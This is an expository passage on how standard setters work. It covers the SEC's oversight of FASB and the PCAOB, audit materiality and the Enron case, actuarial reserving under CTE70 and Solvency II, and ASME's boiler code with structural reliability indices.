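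Section 108 of the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* sets the conditions a private body must meet before the SEC can recognise its accounting principles as "generally accepted". For example, most of the body's trustees must have had no ties to an audit firm for at least two years, and its members must decide by majority vote. The SEC must also find that the body can improve financial reporting. The SEC (2003) decided that FASB qualified. It did not ask for public comment because it classed the decision as a policy statement, not a rule.

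The SEC still has a lot of control. It can write its own accounting rules, and the Act does not stop it from recognising a rival to FASB. It also expects the foundation to consider its views before appointing anyone to FASB. The SEC says it does not dictate the outcome of FASB's projects as long as the conclusions serve investor protection, but this is a large exception because the SEC judges what investors need. It has seldom overruled FASB, but in 1978 it refused to make oil and gas companies follow a new FASB standard on the cost of exploration.

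Before Section 109, FASB's parent foundation raised money by selling publications and asking audit firms and companies for donations, so a donor who disliked a standard could threaten to stop giving. Under Section 109, listed companies must pay a fee in proportion to their market value. If FASB needs $50 million, a company that accounts for 1% of the market's total value owes $500,000, whatever it thinks of FASB's latest standard. The foundation has told the SEC (2024) that it takes no contributions from the accounting profession.

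The companies that follow FASB's rules therefore still fund it, but they can't withhold the money. The SEC reviews the fee each year, which gives the agency some of the financial leverage that donors used to have. The fee fell by 11% in 2026, CFO Dive reported, although the foundation said it had based the budget on FASB's planned work. The fee also doesn't stop Congress from pressuring FASB, as it has done over stock options and fair value.

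### From agenda to vote

FASB starts work on a standard when investors, companies or the SEC raise a problem. The staff research it, and the board decides in public whether to add it to the agenda. After more public meetings, the board publishes an exposure draft, a full draft of the standard with the board's reasons and a list of questions. Anyone can send comments. The board then reconsiders the disputed points in public and may issue a second draft. At least four of the seven members must vote for the final standard, and those who vote against it can publish their reasons.

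The standard on leases shows how long this can take. Under the old rules, an airline that borrowed money to buy a plane had to show the debt on its balance sheet, but an airline that rented the same plane for years could often leave out what it owed. In 2005 SEC staff estimated that American listed companies had about $1.25 trillion of such commitments. FASB and the IASB took up the problem together in 2006. They published a discussion paper in 2009 and an exposure draft in 2010. After receiving hundreds of letters, many of them critical, they published a second draft in 2013. FASB issued its final standard in 2016, and listed companies had to apply it from 2019.

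So FASB took about as long as OSHA takes to make a rule, which weakens the argument that private bodies are faster. The delay was partly due to wide consultation, and the second draft did respond to real objections. A task force of about 13 part-time members from audit firms, companies, investors and universities handles narrower questions more quickly, but its answers take effect only if FASB ratifies them.

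The PCAOB also publishes proposals and takes comments before its members vote. Its standards take effect only if the SEC approves them, whereas a FASB standard takes effect unless the SEC steps in. Hagy (2026) reported in *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period* that the PCAOB had never asked the public to comment on its choice of projects before 2026.

### The international board

The IASB's predecessor also dates from 1973, when accountants' associations from Australia, Japan, the United States and several other countries set up a committee to write international standards. The members were part-time delegates of these associations. They could not make companies comply, and many of their early standards let companies account for the same transaction in several ways.

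By the late 1990s, stock market regulators wanted standards they could rely on across borders, and the SEC pressed for an independent board of experts. In 2001 the IASB replaced the committee. Most of its members worked full time, and the trustees of a new foundation chose them, so the accountants' associations lost control. The European Union then required its listed companies to use the IASB's standards from 2005, though it had to approve each standard first.

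A private board in London was now writing rules for thousands of companies, and no government had a say in choosing its members or the trustees who appointed them. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the foundation accepted a monitoring board of public authorities, including the SEC, the European Commission and Japan's financial regulator. The monitoring board approves the trustees, but it doesn't choose the IASB's members and can't veto a standard. It has much less power over the IASB than the SEC has over FASB. Countries have a stronger check because each can refuse a standard. The EU has adopted one standard with parts removed, and the SEC does not let American companies use the international rules in place of FASB's.

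The IASB's foundation cannot tax companies. In early 2001 its fundraisers asked the energy company Enron for $500,000 over five years. According to an email that a Senate committee later published, Enron's chief accountant wanted to know whether the money would bring access to the trustees. Enron never paid, but the question shows why Congress chose a compulsory fee for FASB. The foundation now gets much of its money from national levies and public bodies, though it still accepts contributions from the largest audit firms.

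### How much error can an audit miss?

Auditors test samples of transactions rather than checking every one, then give an opinion on whether the accounts are fair "in all material respects". They promise "reasonable assurance", which the audit standards describe as high but not absolute. An error is "material" if it is big enough or serious enough to matter to investors. Acceptable risk in an audit therefore combines a low probability of missing an error with a limit on how serious a missed error can be.

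Auditing textbooks express the first part as a formula:

audit risk = risk of material misstatement × detection risk

The risk of material misstatement is the chance that the company's accounts contain a material error before the auditor starts work. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests fail to find it. Say an auditor will accept a 5% audit risk and thinks there is a 50% chance of a material error. The detection risk can be up to 10%, since 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If the company's controls are so poor that an error is almost certain, the detection risk can be only about 5%, so the auditor has to test more. The standards do not say what the audit risk should be, so the auditor has to judge both that and the chance of a material error. This makes the formula more useful for planning the work than for measuring its quality.

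Many accountants use a rule of thumb that an error below 5% of profit is immaterial. The SEC staff's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) considers a company that overstated its profit by 4%, or two cents a share. Suppose the company has 100 million shares and earned $50 million, or 50 cents a share, but reported $52 million, or 52 cents. Under the rule of thumb, the $2 million error is immaterial because it is below $2.5 million.

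Now suppose that stock market analysts had expected 51 cents. The error makes the company appear to have beaten a forecast it missed, and its share price could fall sharply if investors knew. Or suppose its managers receive a bonus once profit reaches $51 million, or its bank can call in a loan if profit falls below that level. Under the bulletin, a small error may be material for any of these reasons, or because it turns a loss into a profit or conceals an illegal transaction.

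The SEC's staff accepted 5% as a first step, but wrote that relying on it alone "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". A fixed limit also lets managers deliberately overstate profits by 4.9% if they know that nobody will object to an error of that size. The SEC issued the bulletin because more companies were using "immaterial" adjustments in this way. Profit can also be a poor basis for the limit. A retailer with sales of $1 billion that barely breaks even might have a profit of $100,000, and 5% of that is only $5,000.

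FASB had already declined to set a general numerical threshold, because it thought no formula could capture everything an experienced person would consider. Legally, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably have seen it as significantly changing the overall picture. This test resembles the *Montgomery* rule that doctors must disclose the risks a reasonable patient would care about. But the company's managers and the auditor it pays judge materiality first, and investors can't object to an error nobody has told them about.

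Managers can also use judgment to excuse large errors. Acito, Burks and Johnson, in *The Materiality of Accounting Errors*, studied letters between companies and the SEC. In most of the cases they reviewed, managers had called an error immaterial even though it exceeded 5% of earnings, often by a wide margin. The managers usually admitted this and gave reasons. These companies had drawn questions from the SEC, so they may not be typical, but the study suggests that rejecting a fixed limit doesn't automatically make accounting stricter.

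### How Enron ended the auditors' self-regulation

Arthur Andersen, which had sued over FASB's role, was also Enron's auditor. In 1997 its staff found $51 million of errors in Enron's accounts. Enron refused to correct them and reported a profit of $105 million for the year. Andersen approved the accounts anyway. Andersen's chief executive later told Congress that the errors were less than 8% of Enron's "normalised" earnings, a figure that left out unusual costs and was larger than its reported profit.

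Enron also hid debts and losses in partnerships that it kept out of its own accounts. Accounting guidance at the time allowed a company to leave out a partnership if, among other conditions, an outside investor had put up at least 3% of the partnership's assets. These weak rules helped Enron, which designed deals around the 3% minimum. Enron also broke the rules, because the outside money in one important partnership was less than 3%. In November 2001 Enron cut its reported profits for the previous four years by almost $600 million, and it filed for bankruptcy in December.

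Andersen had a reason to keep Enron happy, since Enron paid it $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work in 2000. As the investigation began, Andersen's staff shredded large numbers of Enron documents. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing listed companies that August. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury incorrectly, but by then little of the firm was left.

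Until then the profession had largely policed itself. Its association wrote the audit standards, and the large firms reviewed one another's work every three years. A Public Oversight Board oversaw the reviews, but the profession funded it and it could not punish firms. Deloitte, one of Andersen's main competitors, reviewed Andersen in 2001. Its favourable report came out in January 2002, a month after Enron's bankruptcy. That same month, the board voted to disband in protest at the SEC's plans to replace it.

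The peer review had found little wrong with Andersen, which had let Enron leave large known errors in its accounts. Government inspectors might also have missed the fraud, since Enron's managers worked hard to deceive people, but few people in Congress were still willing to defend the system. In June 2002 the telecoms company WorldCom, another Andersen client, admitted to misreporting $3.8 billion of costs. The Senate passed its reform bill three weeks later by 97 to 0.

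The resulting Act created the PCAOB as a private non-profit corporation. It has five full-time members, of whom exactly two must be current or former certified accountants, and none may share in an audit firm's profits. Audit firms must register with it before auditing a listed company. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the rest at least every three years, and it can fine firms or bar them from auditing listed companies. Congress also banned auditors from selling their audit clients services such as bookkeeping and the design of financial computer systems.

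The Act let the PCAOB start with the profession's existing audit standards, which it adopted in 2003. Auditors of listed companies therefore followed much the same rules as before at first, but the profession could no longer rewrite those rules or decide who had broken them.

### The PCAOB in 2025 and 2026

Congress originally allowed the SEC to remove PCAOB members only for serious failings. The Supreme Court struck down that protection in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010) because the SEC's commissioners were also understood to be protected from removal, so the president could not dismiss at will either the board's members or the officials who oversaw them. Since *Trump v. Slaughter*, the president can probably dismiss the commissioners at will.

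In 2025, Republicans in the House of Representatives tried to abolish the PCAOB and give its duties to the SEC within a year, as part of a large budget bill that the House passed by 215 votes to 214 in May. Supporters argued that the SEC already controls the PCAOB's rules and budget, so a separate organisation adds cost and duplication. In the *Letter Regarding the Byrd Rule Application to Dismantling the PCAOB* (2025), academics and former board members argued that the plan did not belong in a budget bill, since the PCAOB receives no money from Congress. The Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on its rules, agreed in June that the plan changed policy rather than the budget. It would therefore have needed 60 votes in the Senate, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *Elimination of PCAOB can't remain in budget bill, Senate official rules*, and it dropped out of the bill.

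The SEC could change the PCAOB without a new law. SEC chair Paul Atkins pushed out PCAOB chair Erica Williams in July 2025 (Ho, 2026, *SEC Names New PCAOB Chairman and Board Members, Marking Leadership Shift*). In January 2026 the SEC chose Demetrios Logothetis, a retired partner of the audit firm Ernst & Young, to lead the PCAOB. The other appointees included an official from the White House budget office.

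The SEC also controls the PCAOB's budget in some detail. According to the *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026), the PCAOB sent the SEC an outline of its plans in March 2025 and received guidance. It then submitted a draft budget, which SEC staff discussed with it in several meetings before the SEC responded by letter. The PCAOB adopted its budget in December, and the SEC approved it in January. The White House budget office applies automatic federal spending cuts to the PCAOB, although its fees are not public money under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

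The PCAOB's 2026 budget was 9.4% smaller than the year before. The compulsory fee fell by 18.4%, to $306 million, and the PCAOB expected to lose 47 of its 864 posts by the end of the year, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move*. Some observers told CFO Dive that the aim was to limit enforcement. The SEC cited efficiency in its order, and a smaller budget is consistent with either explanation.

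Changes to the PCAOB's actual work are better evidence of its direction. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026) reported in April that Logothetis wants inspectors to use audit firms' internal assessments to find the riskiest audits, which he thinks could let them inspect more audits. This would also make inspectors rely more on what the firms report about themselves, so its value depends on whether inspectors still pick some audits independently.

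In June the PCAOB proposed to rescind some quality control rules it adopted in 2024. One of them would have required the largest firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control systems (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). Dropping it would save the firms money but remove an independent check while inspectors were planning to rely more on the firms' internal checks. In August the PCAOB announced that it would close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

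Umesh (2026) reported in November, in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, that the PCAOB has since adopted a plan for 2026 to 2030 and a $350 million budget for 2027. The budget is about 3% smaller than in 2026 and, like every PCAOB budget, needs the SEC's approval.

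## How do actuaries decide how large a safety margin an insurer must hold?

A life insurer collects premiums today for claims that may not come due for fifty years. Until then it keeps a reserve, which is money set aside for policies it has already sold, and some capital as an extra cushion. If the reserve is too small, the company can look profitable for decades before it fails. If it is too large, customers pay more than they need to. An auditor can't check a reserve against invoices, as they could with last year's sales, because a reserve is a forecast. Regulators therefore rely on actuaries, who estimate the cost of uncertain events such as deaths and falls in interest rates.

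### The appointed actuary's opinion

In the United States, the states regulate insurance. Each year a life insurer sends state regulators its accounts and an actuary's signed opinion on whether its reserves are adequate. The insurer's board appoints the actuary and the insurer pays them, but the opinion is for the regulator. Like an engineer's seal on a drawing, the signature makes a named person answerable for a judgment that officials seldom redo.

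The appointed actuary has to consider the insurer's assets as well as its promises to policyholders. Suppose an insurer holds bonds that mature in five years against promises that run for thirty. If interest rates fall, it will have to reinvest the money at lower rates and may run short. Actuarial Standard of Practice (ASOP) No. 22, the profession's standard for the actuary's opinion on reserves, has the actuary test whether the reserves would be enough in "moderately adverse" conditions, meaning unfavourable but not extreme ones. The standard attaches no probability to the phrase, so the actuary decides how bad a future the insurer must be ready for.

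An actuary who is too lenient can lose the right to do this work. The *Valuation Manual* (2023) is the rulebook of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members are the states' chief insurance regulators. It disqualifies an actuary if a commissioner finds, after a hearing, that the actuary was dishonest or incompetent. It also disqualifies an actuary if a commissioner has rejected one of their opinions in the past five years for breaking the rules, which include the profession's own standards.

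### How the profession binds its members

The Actuarial Standards Board (ASB) has written those standards since 1988. According to the board's *Who We Are*, the presidents and presidents-elect of three actuarial societies choose its nine members. No regulator can veto a standard, whereas the SEC can overrule FASB. Volunteer committees usually write the drafts. The board publishes each draft for comment, generally for at least 60 days, and six members must vote for the final text.

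The standards mostly set out what actuaries should consider, document and disclose, and seldom give numbers. The American actuarial societies share a code of conduct that requires members to follow the standards. A separate disciplinary board considers complaints and can recommend anything from counselling to expulsion. Expulsion could end a career in life insurance, because an appointed actuary must belong to the American Academy of Actuaries, the parent body of the Actuarial Standards Board.

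Actuaries may depart from a standard for any reason they consider appropriate, as long as they disclose it. OSHA doesn't give employers that freedom with its benzene limit. The actuarial rule deals with the problem Judge Friendly identified in *Simon*, that people write standards with ordinary conditions in mind. But a written explanation protects the public only if some of its readers can tell a good reason from a bad one. State insurance departments employ actuaries who can do this, but most people with a pension or a policy can't.

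The Actuary's *The Life of an ASOP* explains that actuarial standards are also meant to satisfy regulators that the profession is reliable, so that legislatures and regulators need not set the standards themselves. This has worked only partly in life insurance, because the commissioners' manual fixes much of the calculation.

### Replacing formulas with simulations

American regulators used to set life insurers' reserves almost entirely by formula, with a prescribed table of death rates and interest rate. Formulas are easy to check, but they worked poorly once insurers began to sell policies with complicated guarantees. In 2012 the NAIC adopted its manual, which applies to policies sold since 2017. The manual introduced "principle-based" reserving, in which the insurer chooses some of the methods or assumptions itself.

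The commissioners amend the manual by vote. A change needs the support of at least three-quarters of those voting, and those in favor must represent states with more than 75% of the relevant premiums. State law then makes the text binding. For example, Green's *Oklahoma adopts 2025 Valuation Manual for life and health insurers* reports that the state's commissioner issued an order in December 2025 that put the latest amendments into effect four weeks later. The manual can therefore change every year, while most of OSHA's borrowed limits have stayed the same for decades.

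For an ordinary life insurance policy, the manual combines three calculations. The first is still a formula and serves as a floor. The second projects the insurer's income and payments through a single economic scenario that the regulators prescribe. The third repeats the projection for many random scenarios. Broadly, the insurer must hold the largest of the results that apply to its policies.

Small insurers can claim an exemption from all this, and larger ones can skip the random scenarios for policies whose cost barely depends on the economy. One test for this uses the ratio

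(b − a) / c

where *a* is the reserve the policies need in a baseline scenario, *b* is the largest reserve they need in any of 15 others, and *c* is the present value of the benefits in the baseline. The ratio has to be below 6%. If *a* is $100 million, *b* is $110 million and *c* is $200 million, the ratio is 5% and the policies pass. For many policies, a qualified actuary can instead certify that they carry no material risk from interest rates or volatile investments. The supporting analysis should be detailed enough for another actuary to follow.

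### How CTE70 sets the margin

In each random scenario, the insurer's model tracks its assets year by year and finds the worst point. If the insurer starts with $100 million and its shortfall at the worst point is worth $8 million in today's money, it would have needed about $108 million at the start. If it always has at least $5 million to spare in a milder scenario, also in today's money, $95 million would have been enough. The worst point counts even if the insurer would later have recovered, because it has to pay claims when they fall due.

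The insurer then ranks the scenarios by how much money each would require. The required reserve is based on the "conditional tail expectation" at the 70% level, or CTE70, which is the average of the worst 30% of scenarios. Suppose there are only ten scenarios, and they require the following amounts in millions of dollars:

80, 85, 90, 95, 100, 105, 110, 120, 140, 190

The mean of all ten is 111.5. The worst 30% are the last three, so

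CTE70 = (120 + 140 + 190) / 3 = 150

The insurer must hold $150 million, which would be enough in nine of the ten scenarios. That is $38.5 million more than it needs on average.

Now suppose the worst scenario requires $280 million rather than $190 million. CTE70 rises to (120 + 140 + 280) / 3 = $180 million. A simpler rule, such as holding enough for seven scenarios out of ten, would give $110 million in both cases because it doesn't depend on how bad the worst outcomes are. CTE70 does, but an insurer holding that amount would still be $100 million short in the worst scenario, compared with $40 million before.

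CTE70 provides only part of the safety margin. The insurer must also use more cautious assumptions than its best estimates. If it expects 10 of every 1,000 customers to die in a year, it might assume 10.5. For annuities, which pay an income for life, caution means assuming fewer deaths, since the insurer loses money when customers live longer. The insurer must then hold capital on top of the reserve, in an amount set by a separate formula.

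### What the regulator fixes and what the actuary judges

| Part of the calculation | Fixed by regulators | Left to the insurer and its actuaries |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerance | The average of the worst 30% of scenarios | Any extra amount for material risks the model misses |
| Economy | The method for generating interest rates and share prices | How the insurer would invest and respond, within limits |
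| Deaths | The table of death rates for the floor | Expected death rates among its own customers, within limits, plus a margin |
| Cancelled policies | The cancellation rates for the floor | Expected cancellations, plus a margin |

The judgments in the right-hand column can matter more than the choice of CTE70, because averaging the worst 30% of scenarios gives little protection if all the scenarios share a mistaken assumption. In the 1980s and 1990s, for example, American insurers sold policies that paid for care in old age, and assumed that many customers would cancel before they needed it. Far fewer did, and claims lasted longer than expected. In 2018 General Electric, which still owned a large block of these policies, said it would have to add about $15 billion to its reserves over seven years.

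The regulators also depend on the profession for some of their own rules. The manual tells actuaries to use "relevant" past experience, but it says the actuarial literature has no agreed definition of relevant information and refers them to two of the ASB's standards. The ASB has begun to revise one of these, ASOP No. 52, on principle-based reserves.

Recent changes have extended principle-based reserving while leaving less room for judgment. Insurers could start using the approach for most non-variable annuities in January 2026 and must use it from 2029, according to Cueto (2025), in *VM-22 guidelines set to reshape annuity reserving*. Regulators also prescribe their own calculation as a check on insurers' assumptions for these products. NAIC documents show that an amendment for 2027 confirms this figure is not a safe harbour, so an insurer cannot defend weak assumptions simply by pointing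 to it. The regulators also introduced a new economic scenario generator in 2026. A draft NAIC amendment would let insurers phase in its effects over 36 months. According to notes on the draft, the life insurers' trade association supplied the wording.

An insurer can also try to avoid the rules by passing its policies to a reinsurer, a company that insures insurers, in a place that requires smaller reserves. Mondaq reported that a new guideline requires American insurers to test whether the reserves are still adequate after some such deals. It applies where the business depends heavily on investment returns.

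### Solvency II

The European Union's Solvency II directive, which has applied since 2016, requires an insurer to hold enough capital to have a 99.5% chance of being able to cover its obligations a year later. Legislators have therefore accepted a 1-in-200 chance each year that an insurer with the minimum capital will fail.

Experts supply the model that turns this percentage into an amount of money. Most insurers use a standard formula, which tests them against shocks such as a fall in the share prices of companies in developed countries. The fall is set at 39% and then adjusted for market conditions. An insurer can use its own model instead if its supervisor approves. Solvency II requires insurers to employ people with actuarial knowledge, but those people need not belong to an actuarial society.

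The European 99.5% and the American 70% can't be compared directly. The American figure, CTE70, sets a reserve for the whole life of the policies, before any capital is added, while the European figure sets the capital an insurer needs to get through a single year. An insurer that began each of ten years with exactly that much capital would have about a 4.9% chance (1 − 0.995¹⁰) of failing at some point, assuming the years were independent.

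Unlike CTE70, the European test ignores how bad the worst outcomes are. If a model simulates 1,000 possible years, the insurer must be able to meet its obligations in 995 of them. The requirement is the same whether the insurer would fall short by €1 million or €1 billion in the other five. The size of the shortfall matters to policyholders, who bear part of it if no guarantee scheme covers it.

Solvency II separates the legislators' work from the experts' more clearly than the German reactor law in the Kalkar case, because the legislators set a numerical standard of 99.5%. But nobody has enough relevant data to observe a one-in-200-year loss directly, so actuaries have to estimate it with models. Two competent teams could estimate it at €300 million and €450 million for the same insurer, and both could claim to have met the standard. The supervisor therefore has to understand the models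 as well as check the percentage.

### Equitable Life and the end of British self-regulation

Equitable Life, founded in 1762, was a British insurer owned by its customers. Until 1988 it sold pensions that guaranteed a minimum rate for turning savings into a lifelong income. In the 1990s interest rates fell and people lived longer, so the guarantees became expensive. Equitable had little money to spare because it had paid out most of its returns to customers as bonuses. It tried to save money by giving smaller final bonuses to customers who used the guarantee, but the House of Lords ruled in 2000 that it could not. The ruling cost it about £1.5 billion. Equitable stopped taking new customers that December and cut the value of many people's savings the following year.

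From 1991 to 1997, Roy Ranson was both Equitable's chief executive and its appointed actuary. Regulators relied on the appointed actuary to warn them if the management took too many risks, but Ranson was running the company himself. Lord Penrose, a judge whose official inquiry reported in 2004, mainly blamed Equitable but also criticised the regulators and raised concerns about the actuarial profession.

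The government then asked the economist Sir Derek Morris to review the whole profession. HM Treasury's *Morris Review of the Actuarial Profession* (2005) found that the profession's standards had been weak or ambiguous and that people saw them as "influenced by commercial interests". Nobody actively monitored whether members followed them. Clients did little to hold actuaries to account either, since many could not judge the advice and trusted their actuary. Pension schemes and insurers put fewer than 10% of actuarial contracts out to tender in any year.

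When Morris published similar criticisms in an interim report, the president of the Institute of Actuaries replied that many of the events dated from the late 1980s and that "we are a different profession" (The Independent, *Actuaries blasted after pensions crisis*, 2004). Morris agreed that most actuaries were skilled and conscientious, but did not think self-regulation could restore public confidence. He also rejected a dedicated government regulator as too costly for a profession with only 4,500 fully qualified practising members. He recommended that the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which already oversaw accountants, take over the technical standards and supervise the profession's self-regulation, though the profession could keep writing its ethical rules.

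The FRC took over writing the technical standards from the actuarial profession in 2006. The profession also stopped paying for all of the work, as actuaries shared the £1.7 million cost with pension schemes and insurers, according to Professional Pensions. It kept its legal monopoly on certain roles in life insurance and pensions because Morris thought nobody else yet had the skills to value such long-term promises.

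Independent standards alone probably would not have saved Equitable's customers, because Ranson had so much power. In December 2004 the financial regulator dealt with that problem more directly by abolishing the role of appointed actuary at life insurers and requiring their auditors to take advice from a separate "reviewing actuary".

American actuaries have kept more control over their profession. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Professionalism Update from the Academy* (2021) still described the US profession as self-regulated. In Canada, a board called APOB, which includes people from outside the profession, oversees both standard setting and professional conduct.

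### The dispute over public pensions

American states and cities promise pensions to their workers, and actuaries estimate how much money the funds need. Federal funding rules for private employers' pensions don't apply to these plans, so actuarial standards matter more. The main dispute is over the discount rate, the interest rate actuaries use to convert future payments into today's value.

Suppose a city must pay $1 million in pensions in 20 years. Its pension fund owns shares and expects to earn 7% a year, so it values the promise at $1,000,000 / 1.07²⁰, or about $258,000. If it used a 4% return on safe bonds instead, it would value the promise at $1,000,000 / 1.04²⁰, or about $456,000. A fund with $258,000 therefore has all the money it needs at the 7% rate, but only 57% of it at the 4% rate.

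Many economists prefer the bond rate. They argue that the city must pay the pension even if shares do badly, so expecting high returns doesn't reduce what it owes. A post in *ASOP 4 Update*, on the actuarial forum GoActuary, agreed and argued that the usual figures understate what governments owe. Pension funds reply that they can wait out bad years and don't intend to hold only bonds. They say that setting contributions as if they held only bonds would make today's taxpayers pay too much.

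The profession handled this dispute slowly and at times defensively. The Actuarial Standards Board first asked for comments in 2014, then held a public hearing and published three drafts, which drew 67, 19 and 7 letters. In 2016, the Academy and the Society of Actuaries disbanded a joint task force after some of its members wrote a paper supporting the economists' view. The board's revised ASOP No. 4, *Measuring Pension Obligations and Determining Pension Plan Costs or Contributions* (2021), took effect in February 2023.

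The revised standard requires actuaries to disclose a second figure, based on low-risk bond rates, when they value a pension fund to help set its contributions. They must also explain what the figure means for the security of people's pensions. But the fund can still set contributions using its expected return, and the ASB said it was not suggesting that the new figure was the "right" one. If a state passes a law that fixes the discount rate for its own workers' pensions, the actuary can no longer treat that rate as beyond question, and should assess whether the assumptions as a whole are too optimistic.

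NCPERS's *ASOP 4 Toolkit*, from an association of public pension funds, presents the new figure as evidence of how expensive an all-bond portfolio would be. By that reading, the $198,000 gap in the city's case is money that taxpayers can expect to save. Critics see the gap as a measure of the investment risk that future taxpayers bear without compensation. They disagree about how much risk one generation may pass to the next, which arithmetic can't settle, and the ASB was probably right not to decide it for elected officials. But disclosure is the easiest reform for pension funds to accept because, as one actuary says in PLANSPONSOR's *Key Actuarial Changes for Public Pension Plans in 2023*, it shouldn't have any effect on how they are funded.

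### Models that actuaries did not build

Much of this work depends on computer models, which ASOP No. 56 covers. Under this standard, actuaries who rely on someone else's model should try to understand its purpose, how it broadly works, what its results are most sensitive to and where it is weak. If they can't get this information or can't follow how the model works, they should disclose how much they relied on it.

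The Actuarial Standards Board has no separate standard on AI. None of the projects in its *2025 Annual Report* (2026) or the drafts it announced in 2026 are about AI. The drafts cover subjects such as reinsurance and catastrophe losses. The main American guidance on AI is a discussion paper, the American Academy of Actuaries' *Actuarial Professionalism Considerations for Generative AI* (2024). The Academy reasons that generative AI is a model, so ASOP No. 56 already applies to it.

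British guidance is more specific. The FRC (2024) has published examples of how its general standard applies to machine learning, covering bias, governance, model stability and how well actuaries understand and explain the models. Its earlier *Research on the use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2023) found that actuaries worried about people relying on results without understanding their limits.

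Ingram's *AI Meets AW (Actuarial Wisdom)* reports that about 80% of respondents to a Society of Actuaries survey in summer 2025 used AI, though mostly for less than five hours a week. Hulme's *Professionalism in the Age of AI* quotes a former ASB chair who said that the existing standards work well for AI and that he often reminds colleagues of their duty to understand the basics of a model. Another actuary pointed out that they may have to answer for results from models they did not build and that change over time.

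ASOP No. 56 lets an actuary use a model that nobody can fully explain, provided the actuary discloses this. This works when the model drafts a report that the actuary can check line by line. But when a model predicts how many customers will cancel their policies over thirty years, the commissioner learns from the disclosure that the reserve is uncertain, and neither the commissioner nor the actuary can use it to work out how much larger the reserve should be.

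## How do engineering codes turn a tolerable failure rate into a design rule?

Unlike an actuary, who works out a safety margin for each insurer, an engineer designing a beam or a boiler usually takes the margin from a published code. A committee has already decided how much risk to tolerate and expressed that decision as numbers the engineer can use in ordinary calculations. One of the most influential American codes was developed after an explosion.

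### The boiler code

In March 1905 an old steam boiler, in use as a backup while the newer one was out for maintenance, exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. It shot through three floors and the roof, and the building collapsed. Falling beams trapped many workers, and burning coals and broken gas pipes set fire to the wreckage. The disaster killed 58 people and injured more than a hundred. Boilers had been exploding throughout the nineteenth century, but no American state had a legal code for them, according to *Engineering History*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME).

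Massachusetts set up a five-man Board of Boiler Rules. The rules it published in 1908 limited pressure in cast-iron boilers to 25 pounds per square inch, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. Other states began to follow, and manufacturers saw that they might have to build to different rules in each one. In 1911 ASME formed a committee to write a single code, which it published in 1915 as a 114-page book. The code now fills 28 books, 12 of them on nuclear power plants, ASME reports. Most American states and Canadian provinces have made it law.

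A government board wrote the first rules, and a private society took over partly because it could work across state borders. A later section covers how much the code reduced explosions.

### How a code committee votes

ASME still writes the code through volunteer committees, and it classifies members by the business interest of whoever supports their committee work. ASME's *Consensus Process for Standards Development* (2024) lists manufacturers, installers, owners, designers, insurers and regulators among its examples of these categories. Under ASME (2015), no category may supply more than a third of a safety committee's members unless the other categories and a supervisory board agree. Members vote as individuals, not on behalf of their employers.

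A proposal needs two-thirds of the votes and the support of more than half of the whole committee. The committee must answer each objection and try to resolve it. If it can't, the members read the objection and vote again. The public has 30 to 60 days to comment, and objectors can appeal. The supervisory board and ANSI then check mainly that the committee followed its procedures.

Suppose a committee has 30 members and ten of them come from boiler manufacturers, which is normally the most the rules allow. If all ten oppose a stricter rule and everyone else supports it, the rule passes with exactly the two-thirds it needs. If one of the other 20 members abstains, the rule fails with 19 votes out of 30, because abstentions still count towards the total. The manufacturers therefore can't loosen the code on their own, but they can stop the committee from tightening it if just one other member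 abstains.

Money also affects who takes part. Each member must have someone to pay for their travel and time (ASME 2010). Insurers have reason to pay, since they lose money when boilers explode. Factory workers and people who live near a boiler have no category of their own in the 2024 list, and probably find it harder to get funding. Members can also misuse their positions despite the rules on balance, as they did in the *Hydrolevel* case, which the next section describes.

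### From a safety factor to a probability

Until the 1960s, building codes mostly relied on a single safety factor. For example, engineers might keep the stress in a steel beam below 60% of the level at which steel starts to deform permanently, a safety factor of 5/3. Nobody knew how likely such a beam was to fail, and NIST's *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a retrospective from the US standards laboratory, describes this number as a value judgment based on experience.

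Engineers have since learned to estimate that probability. Let *R* be the strength of a beam and *S* the load on it, in the same units. Neither is known exactly, since steel varies from batch to batch and nobody can predict the heaviest snowfall. The beam fails if *R* is less than *S*. If *R* and *S* are independent and each follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, then the margin *R* − *S* is also normal. Its mean is the difference between the two means, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. The "reliability index", β, is the number of standard deviations between the average margin and zero:

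β = (mean *R* − mean *S*) / √(var *R* + var *S*)

The probability of failure is Φ(−β), where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value.

Say the average strength is 200 and the average load is 100, with standard deviations of 20 and 15. Then

β = (200 − 100) / √(20² + 15²) = 100 / 25 = 4

and the probability of failure is about 3 in 100,000. Now double both standard deviations, to 40 and 30. The denominator becomes 50, β falls to 2, and the probability of failure rises to about 2 in 100.

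On average, both beams are twice as strong as they need to be, so a safety factor based on averages would be 2 for each. But the second beam is about 700 times as likely to fail. To raise its β to 4, the engineer would have to increase its average strength from 200 to 300, assuming the spread stayed the same. A sensible margin therefore depends on how much engineers know about the material and the load.

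The result also depends on the shape of the distributions. Strengths can't be negative, and extreme loads are more common than a normal distribution implies, so engineers often use other formulas. *Load and Resistance Factor Design* gives one based on logarithms:

β = ln(mean *R* / mean *S*) / √(V_R² + V_S²)

Here V_R and V_S are the standard deviations divided by the means. For the first beam they are 0.10 and 0.15, so β is about 3.8 and the probability of failure is roughly 6 in 100,000. The means and standard deviations haven't changed, but the estimated risk has nearly doubled. Estimates of very small probabilities are always this sensitive, because they depend on extreme events that hardly anyone has observed.

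The calculation also leaves out mistakes, such as the design change behind the Kansas City walkway collapse. Engineers therefore use β mainly to compare designs and don't treat the failure rate it implies as a forecast of how many buildings will collapse.

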